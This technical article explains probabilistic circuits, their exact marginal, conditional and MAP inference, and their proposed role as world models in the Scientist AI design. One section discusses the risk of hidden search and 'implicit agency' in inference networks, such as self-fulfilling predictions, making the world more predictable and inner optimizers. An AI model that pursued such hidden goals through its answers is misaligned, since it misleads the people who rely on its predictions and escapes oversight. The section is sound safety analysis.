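# Probabilistic circuits as world models: exact inference, expressiveness and hidden search

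## World models, posterior inference and the worry about hidden search

A probabilistic circuit is a model of a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every complete description of a situation. It is a graph of weighted sums and products over simple distributions. Restrictions on the graph's shape let us compute many kinds of probability exactly in time proportional to the graph's size, while computing them exactly is infeasible for most other probabilistic models. Computer scientists developed circuits for machine learning and for reasoning with incomplete information, and some call them sum-product networks or probabilistic arithmetic circuits.

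Some AI safety proposals for systems that predict without pursuing goals rely on a world model, which assigns probabilities to states of the world and to what an observer would see in them. Exact answers from a rich world model usually take too much computation, so the proposals add a neural network that learns to approximate them. The worry is that training this network rewards internal search that no designer specified. If a probabilistic circuit could serve as the world model, exact arithmetic could replace the network.

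### Marginal, conditional and MAP queries

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use wet grass to illustrate the difficulty of inference. The example has three yes-or-no facts about a morning: whether it rained in the night, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet. A joint distribution gives each of the eight possible combinations a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to one. The probabilities used here are invented.

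| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass wet | Grass dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| yes | off | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| no | on | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| no | off | 0.08 | 0.56 |

To answer a marginal query, we compute the probability that some variables take particular values by summing over all the others. The probability of wet grass is the sum of the wet column, 0.40, and the probability of rain is the sum of the first two rows, 0.20.

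A conditional query computes the probability of some variables given observed values of others, as a ratio of two marginals. The distribution over the unobserved variables given the evidence is called the posterior. For example, the probability of rain given wet grass is P(rain, wet) / P(wet) = 0.19 / 0.40 = 0.475, more than double the probability before the grass was observed. Also learning that the sprinkler ran lowers it to 0.04 / 0.17, or about 0.24, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This effect is known as explaining away, and Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, counts it among the ways probability matches common sense.

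A MAP (maximum a posteriori) query finds the most probable joint assignment to the unobserved variables. In the wet lawn example, this is rain with the sprinkler off, which has probability 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. Choosing the more probable value of each variable separately gives no rain with the sprinkler off, because given wet grass, no rain is slightly more probable than rain and the sprinkler is more likely to be off than on. But that combination (heavy dew, say) has a probability of only 0.20. MAP queries can be hard even in models where marginals are easy to compute.

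### The exponential sum

All of this is addition and division. Peharz reduces probabilistic reasoning to a sum rule, which removes unknown variables by adding over their values, and a product rule, which brings in observations. For a question about q, evidence e and remaining hidden variables h, the two rules give

P(q | e) = Σ_h P(q, e, h) / Σ_q′ Σ_h P(q′, e, h).

The difficulty is that the number of terms in the numerator doubles with each hidden yes-or-no variable. One variable gives two terms, but 100 variables, which could describe only a very small world, give 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that performed 10^18 additions per second would need about 40,000 years to sum them.

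Some questions can be answered without a sum over possibilities. The probability that the grass is wet given rain runs from cause to effect, and a model may simply contain it as a number. The probability of rain given wet grass is harder, as Bengio and colleagues explain, because computing it means adding up the alternative causes (snow, sleet and so on) and the things the question leaves unstated, such as whether the sprinkler was on. Most questions people ask are of this second kind, since they mention a few facts and leave everything else unspecified.

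If the 100 hidden variables were independent of one another, the sum would split into a product of 100 sums with two terms each, which is much faster to compute. Probabilistic graphical models, which draw variables as nodes and direct dependencies as edges, make it possible to exploit such independences. But the time exact inference takes in these models still grows exponentially with tree-width, roughly a measure of how far the graph departs from a tree. Peharz adds that inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. A type of query is called tractable on a class of models if some procedure computes it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the model.

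### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a design by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In the 2025 version it has two parts, a world model and an "inference machine". The world model generates theories, each a set of statements linked by cause and effect, and weights every theory T by its posterior probability given the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) · P(D | T).

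The prior P(T) falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so that ten extra bits divide it by 2^10 = 1024. The likelihood P(D | T) measures how well the theory accounts for the data. The inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y averaged over all theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | X, D).

The averaging is meant to improve safety. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that some action will cause harm. The average then gives a substantial probability of harm, whereas a network trained by ordinary methods might learn either theory and make confident predictions from it. This matters because the designers want to use the system as a guardrail for other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic program that proposes to deploy a software patch; the predictor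 would forecast the consequences.

Separating the world model from inference also shows that inference takes most of the computation. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on one page of code, and inference to optimal play, which no computer can work out exactly. Similarly, the equations of physics are short but infeasible to solve exactly for a large molecule. In this picture, the world model can be compact and legible, while the inference machine is a large neural network.

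Later work by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, keeps the aim but makes the division less clear. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the design on a single Predictor, which estimates the probability that a natural-language statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 might be 0.05. An auxiliary network, the Explainer, suggests a few unobserved statements relevant to a query. The Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over several such sets. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the causal world model as implicit in the trained estimator until a generator extracts fragments of it. A circuit would fit much more easily into the 2025 design, which has an explicit place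 for a world model, than into the later one, where the world model exists only in the weights of the network that answers the questions.

### Amortized inference

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods are an older way to approximate a posterior. They move through the space of explanations in small random steps and record how often they visit each one. They can take a very long time to cross from one cluster of good explanations to another, and they must start again for every new query.

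Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. The world model generates synthetic cases, including the values of variables that a real observer would never see, so each case provides a question and its answer. A neural network, called an inference network, outputs a probability for the answer. A loss function scores that output, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. After enough cases, the network can answer a new question in one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output with a limited number of operations.

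With the common logarithmic loss it is easy to see what training aims at. If p is the world model's distribution and q the network's, the expected loss is

E[−log q(Y | X)] = H(Y | X) + E_X[KL(p(· | X) ‖ q(· | X))].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains in the answer even for a perfect reasoner, and no network can change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only where q equals p, so only the exact posterior gets the best possible score. Bengio and colleagues favour related objectives from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with a frequency proportional to a given score. These objectives also reach their optimum at the correct conditional probability. The world model can generate as many cases as the hardware can process, so only computing power limits how close the network gets to that probability.

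It is still hard to learn. Peharz points out that an ordinary classifier learns one conditional distribution, such as a label given an image, and cannot fill in a missing part of the image. The Scientist AI needs a single network that can answer every question. Each variable in a query can be the target, given or left unspecified, so n variables allow 3^n query patterns.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a network with finite training may miss whole regions of good explanations, or find a region and get its details wrong. These errors can also affect the world model, because at scale the inference machine itself has to estimate how well each theory fits the data. It will tend to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. Bengio and colleagues think this is why a system with limited computing power would rely on chemistry rather than quantum mechanics for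 large molecules.

### From accuracy to hidden search

Hidden search is a process of generating and comparing candidates that a network has learned and no designer specified. The tree search in the Go program AlphaGo does not count, because programmers wrote it and can read it. The Explainer's sampling of statements does not count either.

1. Exact answers are expensive. No forward pass of realistic size can add up 2^100 terms.
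2. Training rewards accuracy. Of two networks with the same budget, the one that comes closer to the posterior gets the lower loss, whatever goes on inside it.
3. Searching is one way to come closer, so a network may learn to search inside its forward pass.

The third step is plausible because a few terms often dominate the sum. In the wet lawn example, rain alone and the sprinkler alone make up 0.28 of the total 0.40. With 100 hidden variables, a network that could propose likely explanations, score them and keep the best would do much better than one that sampled blindly. But a network might also do well with learned shortcuts that involve no search, and we can't tell from the argument from incentives whether training will find search or shortcuts.

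Searching for good explanations is harmless in itself. If the search ranks candidates by their probability under the world model, the result is a decent approximation of the posterior. The search becomes dangerous when the ranking also comes to depend on how the answer would affect the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that nobody requested and that the system's answers may not reveal. LawZero illustrates this risk with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match.

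The 2025 paper describes several ways agency might emerge in a question-answering system. A system that maximized its long-run accuracy would have reason to make the world more predictable. When several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, something has to choose between them. A question whose premise has probability zero has no defined answer, so the output is free to vary. A theory that fits the data might contain hidden directives. The designers' safeguards are a training objective that does not depend on the real world, questions posed as if the answer had no effect, no memory between queries, and the penalty on long theories.

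They also argue that an inference network never has enough computing power, so any it used to plan a takeover would make its predictions worse somewhere else. This is a fair argument against search that does nothing for prediction, but not against search that improves it. Limited computing power encourages search that improves prediction, and the three-step worry starts from that kind of search.

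Bengio and colleagues take up the objection directly in 2026, under the name of an "inner optimizer". They do not claim that training will produce none. Their argument is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors across safety-critical queries, and that networks with such a pattern are rare. The bound reads

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell,

where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and C_bad is the factor by which training can raise that share. Training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so they expect C_bad to be small. That is an assumption, and they suggest a test for it: check whether gradients and other quantities visible to the optimizer predict which networks are dangerous. Hidden search is a reason for some doubt here. If accuracy favours networks with search machinery,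 and if that machinery makes coordinated errors more likely, C_bad could be large without any reward for consequences. Nor is there a finished system on which to run the test; Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way.

### The circuit proposal

The circuit proposal tries to remove the first step of the worry. If the world model is a probabilistic circuit, one or a few passes through its graph, each a fixed sequence of sums and products, give any marginal or conditional probability exactly. No network has to be trained to approximate the posterior, so no training signal rewards a network for using search to compute it. This is a hypothesis, and it could fail in at least two ways. A circuit of manageable size may be unable to represent a world worth asking about, and the pressure toward search may return in whatever process learns the circuit or prepares its inputs.

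"Exact" here means exact relative to the model. If p* is the true probability of some event, p the world model's and q the reported one, then

|q − p*| ≤ |q − p| + |p − p*|.

Exact inference makes the first term on the right zero and leaves the second unchanged. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their ideal posterior, which can be wrong because of incorrect modelling assumptions, too little data or a bad prior. The table for the lawn has no entry for a neighbour with a garden hose, so a circuit that encoded it would report the table's exact probability of rain, 0.475, even if the neighbour's hose had wet the grass.

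## How a circuit computes marginal and conditional probabilities

A table like the one for the lawn doubles in length with each added yes-or-no variable. A circuit replaces the table with instructions for computing any single entry. If the instructions have the right structure, they can also compute the sum of an enormous number of entries with the same amount of computation as a single entry.

### Leaves, sums and products

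A probabilistic circuit is a directed graph without cycles. It takes in a value for each variable at the bottom and outputs one number at its top node, the root. If N(x) stands for the output of node N on the assignment x, there are three kinds of node:

- a leaf over variable X_i: N(x) = p(x_i), where p is a simple distribution over that variable;
- a product node: N(x) = Π_c N_c(x), where c runs over the node's children;
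- a sum node: N(x) = Σ_c w_c · N_c(x), where the weights w_c are non-negative and normally add up to one.

The root outputs the probability of x. The weights and leaf distributions come from training on data or from translating another model into a circuit. The size of a circuit is its number of edges.

Peharz points out that a circuit with only these rules is as intractable as most other models. Two further restrictions make marginals tractable. Both concern a node's scope, the set of variables in the leaves below it. A circuit is smooth if all children of each sum node have the same scope (older papers call this completeness). It is decomposable if the children of each product node share no variables.

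Together, the restrictions make every node a probability distribution over its scope. Each leaf is a distribution by definition. A product node multiplies distributions over separate groups of variables, which gives a joint distribution in which the groups are independent. A sum node averages distributions over the same variables, which gives a mixture. Applying these steps from the leaves up shows that the root's outputs add up to one over all complete assignments. In many other models, computing the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one requires a sum over exponentially many assignments.

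### Pushing the sum down to the leaves

Suppose we observe some variables, with values e, and want to sum over the rest, h. At a sum node we can change the order of addition:

Σ_h Σ_c w_c N_c(e, h) = Σ_c w_c [Σ_h N_c(e, h)].

Smoothness ensures that every child contains all the variables in h that the node itself contains, so the same sum remains to be done in each child. At a product node with two children, decomposability puts each hidden variable in exactly one of them. The hidden variables then split into h₁ and h₂, the evidence into e₁ and e₂, and the sum factorizes:

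Σ_h₁ Σ_h₂ N₁(e₁, h₁) · N₂(e₂, h₂) = [Σ_h₁ N₁(e₁, h₁)] · [Σ_h₂ N₂(e₂, h₂)].

Repeating these two steps moves the summation down the graph to the leaves, where each sum is 1 because the probabilities of all the values of one variable add up to 1. To compute a marginal, we therefore set the leaves of unobserved variables to 1, set the other leaves to the probabilities of the observed values, and evaluate the circuit as usual. Each edge requires at most one multiplication and one addition, so the time is proportional to circuit size.

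The argument also works for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums. Peharz allows leaves over several variables, such as a multivariate Gaussian, as long as the leaf's marginals are easy to compute.

Van den Broeck and Choi (2023), in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, illustrate marginal queries with questions about traffic, such as the probability that today is a Monday and Westwood Boulevard is jammed. This question doesn't specify the time of day or the state of the other streets, so the answer is a sum over all their possible values. A smaller version of the example needs only two variables, whether it is raining and whether there is a jam.

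In this example, the root is a sum node with weights 0.3 and 0.7 over two product nodes. Component 1 multiplies a rain leaf with P(rain) = 0.9 and a jam leaf with P(jam) = 0.8. Component 2 does the same with P(rain) = 0.2 and P(jam) = 0.3. The circuit has six edges. The table shows two evaluations from the leaves to the root.

| Node | Rain and jam both observed | Only jam observed |
|---|---|---|
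| Rain leaf, component 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Jam leaf, component 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product, component 1 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Rain leaf, component 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Jam leaf, component 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product, component 2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Root | 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.258 | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 |

Since P(rain and jam) = 0.258 and P(jam) = 0.45, P(rain | jam) = 0.258 / 0.45, or about 0.573. If we don't know whether there is a jam, the probability of rain is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Rain and jams are independent within each component, yet seeing a jam makes rain more probable because it makes component 1 more probable, and rain is more likely in that component.

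### What goes wrong without each property

Deleting the rain leaf from component 2 makes the circuit no longer smooth, because the root then averages a distribution over rain and jam with a distribution over jam alone. The outputs for the four complete assignments now add up to 1.7, but setting every leaf to 1 gives a total of 1. With a jam observed, the outputs for rain and for no rain are 0.426 and 0.234, which add up to 0.66, but the marginal evaluation still returns 0.45. Dividing by 0.45 gives a probability of 0.95 for rain given a jam and 0.52 for no rain given a jam, which add up to 1.47 instead of 1.

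This happens because component 2 applies equally to rain and no rain, so a sum over the weather should count it twice. The component has no rain leaf, so the evaluation counts it only once. This is easy to fix by adding a rain leaf with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, doubling the component's weight, and dividing both components' weights by their new total of 1.7. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property" because such repairs are possible whenever the circuit represents a distribution.

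The circuit stops being decomposable if we restore the deleted leaf and give component 1 a second copy of its jam leaf. Component 1's product node then multiplies by 0.8 twice when there is a jam and by 0.2 twice when there is none. The outputs for rain with and without a jam add up to 0.3236, and the outputs for all four complete assignments add up to 0.904, so the correct probability of rain is 0.3236 / 0.904, or about 0.36. The marginal evaluation instead returns 0.41, because it sets both copies of the jam leaf to 1.

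Multiplying out the two copies gives (0.8 + 0.2)² = 0.64 + 0.32 + 0.04. The 0.64 comes from a jam in both copies, and the 0.04 from no jam in both. The excess is the 0.32, which comes from a jam in one copy and no jam in the other, an impossible combination. That term is zero on every complete assignment, but it is added to the total when both leaves are set to 1.

*Sum-Product Networks* (Poon and Domingos, 2012) proves that missing variables under a sum node make the evaluation undercount, and contradictory terms under a product node make it overcount. The paper's condition on product nodes, called consistency, is slightly weaker than decomposability. It allows a variable to appear in two children as long as they cannot require conflicting values for it. This extra freedom adds little, because Peharz showed that any smooth and consistent circuit has a smooth and decomposable equivalent,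 larger by at most a factor proportional to the number of variables.

A circuit can violate both conditions and still be right. Poon and Domingos give an example with two variables,

S = ½ · x₁ · x₂ · x̄₂ + ½ · x₁,

where x₂ is 1 if the second variable can be true and x̄₂ is 1 if it can be false. When we sum out the second variable, the first term contributes ½ where it should contribute nothing, the second contributes ½ where it should contribute 1, and the errors cancel. But each term on its own gives wrong answers. If every node in the circuit has to be correct, both conditions become necessary, and Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, prove a similar result for decomposability itself.

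The structural conditions guarantee a property of the function that the circuit computes. Broadrick, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2024) show in *Polynomial Semantics of Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* that, for yes-or-no variables, a circuit of any shape allows linear-time marginals if it computes a polynomial in which no variable is multiplied by itself or by its own negation. If squares are allowed, computing marginals becomes #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Checking the circuit's shape is still the practical test, because a program can compare scopes node by node without expanding a polynomial that may have exponentially many terms.

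### How many passes each query takes

A circuit computes a marginal probability in one upward evaluation, from the leaves to the root. A conditional probability P(q | e) takes two upward evaluations, one for P(q, e) and one for P(e), and then a division. The two evaluations visit the same nodes in the same order and differ only in the values set at the leaves for the variables in q. Neither involves proposing or comparing candidate explanations.

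This also removes the need to learn 3^n query patterns, as an inference network must. We choose a pattern in a circuit by choosing which leaves to set to 1, and the same six edges of the traffic circuit handle all nine patterns for two variables.

If many questions share the same evidence, it can pay to build a new circuit for the conditional distribution. Peharz shows that the conditional of a mixture is a mixture of conditionals with new weights,

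w′_c = w_c · N_c(e) / Σ_k w_k · N_k(e),

while a product node keeps its form. One upward pass with the evidence supplies every N_c(e) in this formula. In the traffic example, observing a jam changes the root's weights from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.533 and 0.21 / 0.45 = 0.467. The probability of rain in the new circuit is 0.533 × 0.9 + 0.467 × 0.2 = 0.573, as before.

We often want the posterior of every variable at once. With 100 unobserved yes-or-no variables, separate conditional queries would take 101 upward passes, one for the evidence and one for each variable. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2013) treats inference as differentiation and computes all the posteriors with one upward and one downward pass.

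His method gives each value of each variable an indicator λ, a number that is 1 if the evidence permits the value and 0 if it rules the value out. The rain leaf of component 1 becomes 0.9 · λ_rain + 0.1 · λ_dry. Observing rain sets the two indicators to 1 and 0. Leaving the weather open sets both to 1, and the leaf equals 1, just as in the proof above. Written in full, the traffic circuit's output f has one term per complete assignment:

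f = 0.258 · λ_rain · λ_jam + 0.152 · λ_rain · λ_clear + 0.192 · λ_dry · λ_jam + 0.398 · λ_dry · λ_clear.

This is the network polynomial, and for n yes-or-no variables it can have 2^n terms. The circuit is a factored form of it. Since each indicator appears at most once in a term, the derivative of f with respect to λ_rain keeps only the terms that contain λ_rain. If the weather is unobserved, that derivative equals P(rain, e), and dividing it by f(e) gives P(rain | e).

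The downward pass computes all the derivatives together, using the chain rule of calculus:

1. The root has derivative 1.
2. A sum node contributes its own derivative times the edge's weight to each child.
3. A product node contributes its own derivative times the values of the child's siblings, which the upward pass has already computed.
4. A node with several parents adds up their contributions.

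With a jam observed, the two product nodes in the traffic circuit have derivatives 0.3 and 0.7. The rain leaf of component 1 has derivative 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and that of component 2 has 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The derivative for λ_rain is then 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.258, and for λ_dry it is 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.192. Dividing both by 0.45, the probability of a jam, gives posteriors of 0.573 for rain and 0.427 for dry. In a larger circuit, the same downward pass would reach the leaves of every other variable. By Darwiche's count, the two passes together send two numbers along each edge, so the total time is linear in circuit size.

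The derivatives also give the probability of the evidence with one observation changed. Suppose we observe rain and a jam. The derivative with respect to λ_clear is 0.152, the probability of rain and a clear road. Adding this to 0.258, the probability of rain and a jam, gives P(rain) = 0.41. Dividing 0.258 by 0.41 gives 0.63, the probability of a jam given rain alone. A very low value would mean that the observed jam fits badly with the rest of the evidence, and statisticians use this comparison to check whether a model is adequate.

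The single-variable posteriors do not determine the joint posterior. Two variables may each have probability 0.5 given the evidence and still always take the same value, which cannot be inferred from the first derivatives. Another upward pass gives the joint probability for one particular pair. For every pair, Darwiche uses second derivatives, which take time proportional to the number of variables times the size of the circuit. The joint distribution over all the unobserved variables has exponentially many entries, so no method could list them quickly, but the conditional circuit represents the distribution without listing them.

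Inference in a circuit is exact apart from the rounding error in computer arithmetic. If ε is the largest relative error in a single operation, Darwiche bounds the accumulated error in f by ε times the sum, over all non-leaf nodes, of each node's value multiplied by its derivative. The downward pass can also compute this bound. An inference network has no comparable bound, because its error depends on what it has learned.

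### Sum nodes as hidden variables

The traffic circuit has two variables, but one can read a third into it. Call it Z, with values 1 and 2, and let P(Z = 1) = 0.3. Component 1 is then the distribution of rain and jams when Z = 1, component 2 is their distribution when Z = 2, and the root computes

P(x) = Σ_z P(Z = z) · P(x | Z = z).

If a sum node's weights add up to one, they can be read as the prior probabilities of a hidden, or latent, variable that the node sums out. Conditioning the circuit updates these weights by Bayes' rule. For example, observing a jam raises the probability that Z = 1 from 0.3 to 0.533. Z might stand for the season if someone designed the circuit, but if a program learned the circuit from data, Z need not correspond to anything people have a word for. Its probability is equally easy to compute in either case.

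Poon and Domingos describe a circuit as a compact way to write a mixture with exponentially many components. If we multiply 50 copies of the traffic circuit, one for each city, at a new root, the resulting circuit has 350 edges. Each city's hidden variable has two values, so the equivalent flat mixture has 2^50 components, about 10^15. We avoid listing them by applying the distributive law from the bottom up.

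This example is too easy because the cities are independent. Circuits are more interesting when the hidden variables depend on each other and many components share the same parts of the graph. Hidden variables also make MAP queries harder, because we cannot swap a maximum with the sum over a hidden variable, as we can another sum. Determinism removes this obstacle by requiring that at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any complete assignment.

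### A hidden Markov model as a circuit

A hidden Markov model, or HMM, describes a sequence with the help of a hidden state that changes from step to step and emits a symbol at each one. Let the state be a wet spell or a dry spell, each with probability 0.5 on the first day. From one day to the next, the spell continues with probability 0.8 and changes with probability 0.2. It rains with probability 0.9 in a wet spell and 0.2 in a dry one. Over three days, the probability of a sequence of weather x₁, x₂, x₃ is a sum over eight possible histories of the hidden state:

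P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ_h₁,h₂,h₃ P(h₁) P(x₁ | h₁) P(h₂ | h₁) P(x₂ | h₂) P(h₃ | h₂) P(x₃ | h₃).

The circuit has one node for each pair of a day t and a state j. Call its value α_t(j). On the first day, α₁(j) = P(h₁ = j) · P(x₁ | j), which is a leaf with a weight on its edge. On each later day,

α_t(j) = P(x_t | j) · Σ_i P(h_t = j | h_{t−1} = i) · α_{t−1}(i).

The sum over i is a sum node whose children are the previous day's nodes and whose weights are the transition probabilities. A product node then multiplies that sum by a weather leaf, which gives P(x_t | j). The root adds up the values for the last day. All the children of a sum node for day t cover the weather from day 1 to day t − 1, so the circuit is smooth. The weather leaf covers only day t, so the product nodes are decomposable.

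This recursion is the forward algorithm, the standard way to compute probabilities in an HMM. The upward pass through the circuit performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order. The next table shows the calculation of the probability of rain on days 1 and 3 when nobody recorded the weather on day 2, so both leaves for that day are 1.

| Day | Weather | α for a wet spell | α for a dry spell |
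|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| 2 | unrecorded | 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.17 |
| 3 | rain | (0.38 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.3042 | (0.38 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.0424 |

The root returns 0.3042 + 0.0424 = 0.3466. Setting the day 2 leaves to their values for rain and evaluating again gives 0.2715, so the probability that it also rained on day 2 is 0.2715 / 0.3466, or about 0.78. This calculation uses evidence from both before and after day 2. A downward pass would also have given this probability, along with the posterior of the hidden state on each day. In an HMM, the upward and downward passes together are the forward–backward algorithm.

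Some sum nodes in this layout have weights that do not add up to one, such as the single 0.5 on each edge for day 1. The root still outputs correct probabilities, and moving a sum past a weight is valid whatever the weights add up to. Peharz proved that any smooth and decomposable circuit with unnormalized weights has an equivalent circuit with normalized weights on the same graph, and one pass through the graph finds it.

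The three-day circuit has 20 edges, and each further day adds eight, so a 100-day circuit has 796. Its 100 hidden yes-or-no variables have 2^100 possible histories, but the circuit sums over all of them in under two thousand operations. This is possible because each day's state depends only on the previous day's state, so all histories that agree on today's state can share one node.

The same method works for other graphical models, but the size of the circuit depends on the model's structure. Darwiche's compiler removes the variables one at a time, in an order the user chooses, and records the arithmetic as a circuit. Removing the HMM's hidden states from first to last produces the forward layout above. For n variables, the circuit's size is at most proportional to n · exp(w), where w, the width of the order, measures how many variables the compiler must handle together.

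*Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) describes a related way to get a circuit from a junction tree, the standard data structure for exact inference in graphical models. Every junction tree has a corresponding circuit. The circuit again becomes exponentially large when the hidden state is complicated. An HMM with K states needs about K² edges per step. If its state had to record 20 yes-or-no facts, K would be about a million, and with transitions between all states each step would need about 10^12 edges.

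### From arithmetic circuits to probabilistic circuits

Darwiche developed arithmetic circuits as a way to run existing models. An expert or a learning program would first produce a Bayesian network, a graphical model with a directed edge from each variable to those that depend on it. A compiler would then turn the network into a circuit once, in advance, so that a simple device would only have to do the arithmetic. Darwiche and Gregory Provan had proposed an earlier version, called Query-DAGs, in 1997, partly to fit probabilistic reasoning into cheap embedded hardware. The differential method followed in a conference paper in 2000 and a journal article in 2003. Later authors usually cite the journal article.

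When Poon and Domingos presented sum-product networks in 2011, they no longer started from a graphical model. They argued that if inference only needs a circuit of manageable size, a program might as well learn the circuit directly from data, with sum nodes acting as hidden variables. Their original definition used indicators as leaves. Robert Gens and Domingos later restated it in terms of mixtures and of products with disjoint scopes, as *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) recounts. That version is close to the definition used here.

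Sum-product networks also allow unnormalized weights and consistency in place of decomposability, but Peharz's conversions show that neither makes them much more general than arithmetic circuits. He considers determinism the main remaining difference, since arithmetic circuits normally satisfy it and sum-product networks need not.

By then, several groups had arrived at similar graphs under other names, including AND/OR graphs and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. In 2020 YooJung Choi, Antonio Vergari and Guy Van den Broeck grouped them under the name "probabilistic circuits" and classified them by structural properties, matching each property to the queries it makes tractable. Smoothness and decomposability make marginal and conditional queries tractable. Vergari (2024) lists HMMs, tree-shaped models and tensor networks among the models that fit this scheme in *tractable probabilistic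 modeling with probabilistic circuits*.

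## Which queries stay easy and which stay hard

A smooth and decomposable circuit gives any marginal or conditional probability in linear time, yet finding the most probable assignment in the same circuit can take exponential time. Calling a model tractable therefore makes little sense without naming the query. Further restrictions on the circuit make more queries tractable, but a circuit of a given size can then represent fewer distributions.

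A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete assignment, each sum node has at most one non-zero child. It is Q-deterministic, for a chosen set of variables Q, if each sum node that covers any variable in Q has at most one non-zero child after we fix the values of Q and sum out all other variables.

Structured decomposability requires every product node in a circuit to divide its variables according to one fixed binary tree, called a vtree, whose leaves are the variables. Two circuits that follow the same vtree are compatible, meaning they divide their variables in the same way.

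Every query in the table also requires smoothness and decomposability.

| Query | Determinism | Shared vtree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | not needed | not needed | linear |
| Conditional | not needed | not needed | linear |
| MAP | needed | not needed | linear |
| Marginal MAP over variables Q | Q-determinism | not needed | linear |
| Expectation of a function | not needed | model and function | product of the two sizes |
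| Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models | both models | both models | product of the two sizes |
| Probability of a logical constraint | constraint's circuit only | model and constraint | product of the two sizes |
| Effect of an intervention on X, adjusting for Z | determinism for X and Z together | one vtree for the model | quadratic |

Most of these conditions come from *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) and *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023). They are sufficient conditions, so a query may still be tractable on a circuit that doesn't meet them.

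### MAP: replacing sums with maxima

The traffic circuit is not deterministic, because both of its components assign a positive probability to every combination of weather and traffic. A deterministic circuit can represent the same distribution if its root separates rain from dry weather. The root's weights are then 0.41 for rain and 0.59 for dry weather, and the probability of a jam is 0.63 in the rain component and 0.325 in the dry one.

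To answer a MAP query on this circuit, we replace each sum with a maximum:

1. Set each observed leaf to the probability of its observed value. Set each unobserved leaf to the probability of its most probable value, and record that value.
2. At a product node, multiply the children's values. Their recorded assignments cannot conflict, because the children share no variables.
3. At a sum node, keep the largest weighted child and record which one it was.
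4. Follow the recorded choices down from the root and read off the assignment.

With nothing observed, the rain component scores 0.258 and the dry component 0.398. The answer is dry weather and a clear road, and 0.398 is its exact probability. This works because, at a deterministic sum node,

max_x Σ_c w_c N_c(x) = max_c [w_c · max_x N_c(x)].

For any given x, the sum has at most one non-zero term, so replacing the sum with a maximum gives the same value. *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (2016) proves that this method is exact for all deterministic circuits, which it calls selective.

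On the original traffic circuit, the same procedure finds the right assignment but returns a probability of 0.392 instead of 0.398. On other circuits it finds the wrong assignment. We can use a small three-component mixture from *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* as a counterexample, reading its two variables as rain and traffic.

| Component | Weight | P(rain) | P(clear road) | Rain and clear | Dry and clear |
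|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.054 |
| Sum | | | | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| Maximum | | | | 0.216 | 0.240 |

Rain with a clear road is the most probable assignment. Two components contribute substantially to its probability, but taking the maximum counts only one of those contributions, so the procedure returns dry weather with a clear road.

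No known method avoids this problem efficiently, because MAP is NP-hard even for a mixture as simple as this one. The same paper proves this by translating a known hard problem into a circuit. Suppose we want the largest group of party guests in which no two have quarrelled. We build one component for each guest i, in which i attends, everyone who has quarrelled with i stays away, and everyone else attends with probability 1/2. We can choose the weights so that each component adds either zero or the same fixed amount to the probability of a guest list. That probability is then proportional to the number of guests on the list who have not quarrelled with anyone else on it, and the most probable list is the largest group without a quarrel.

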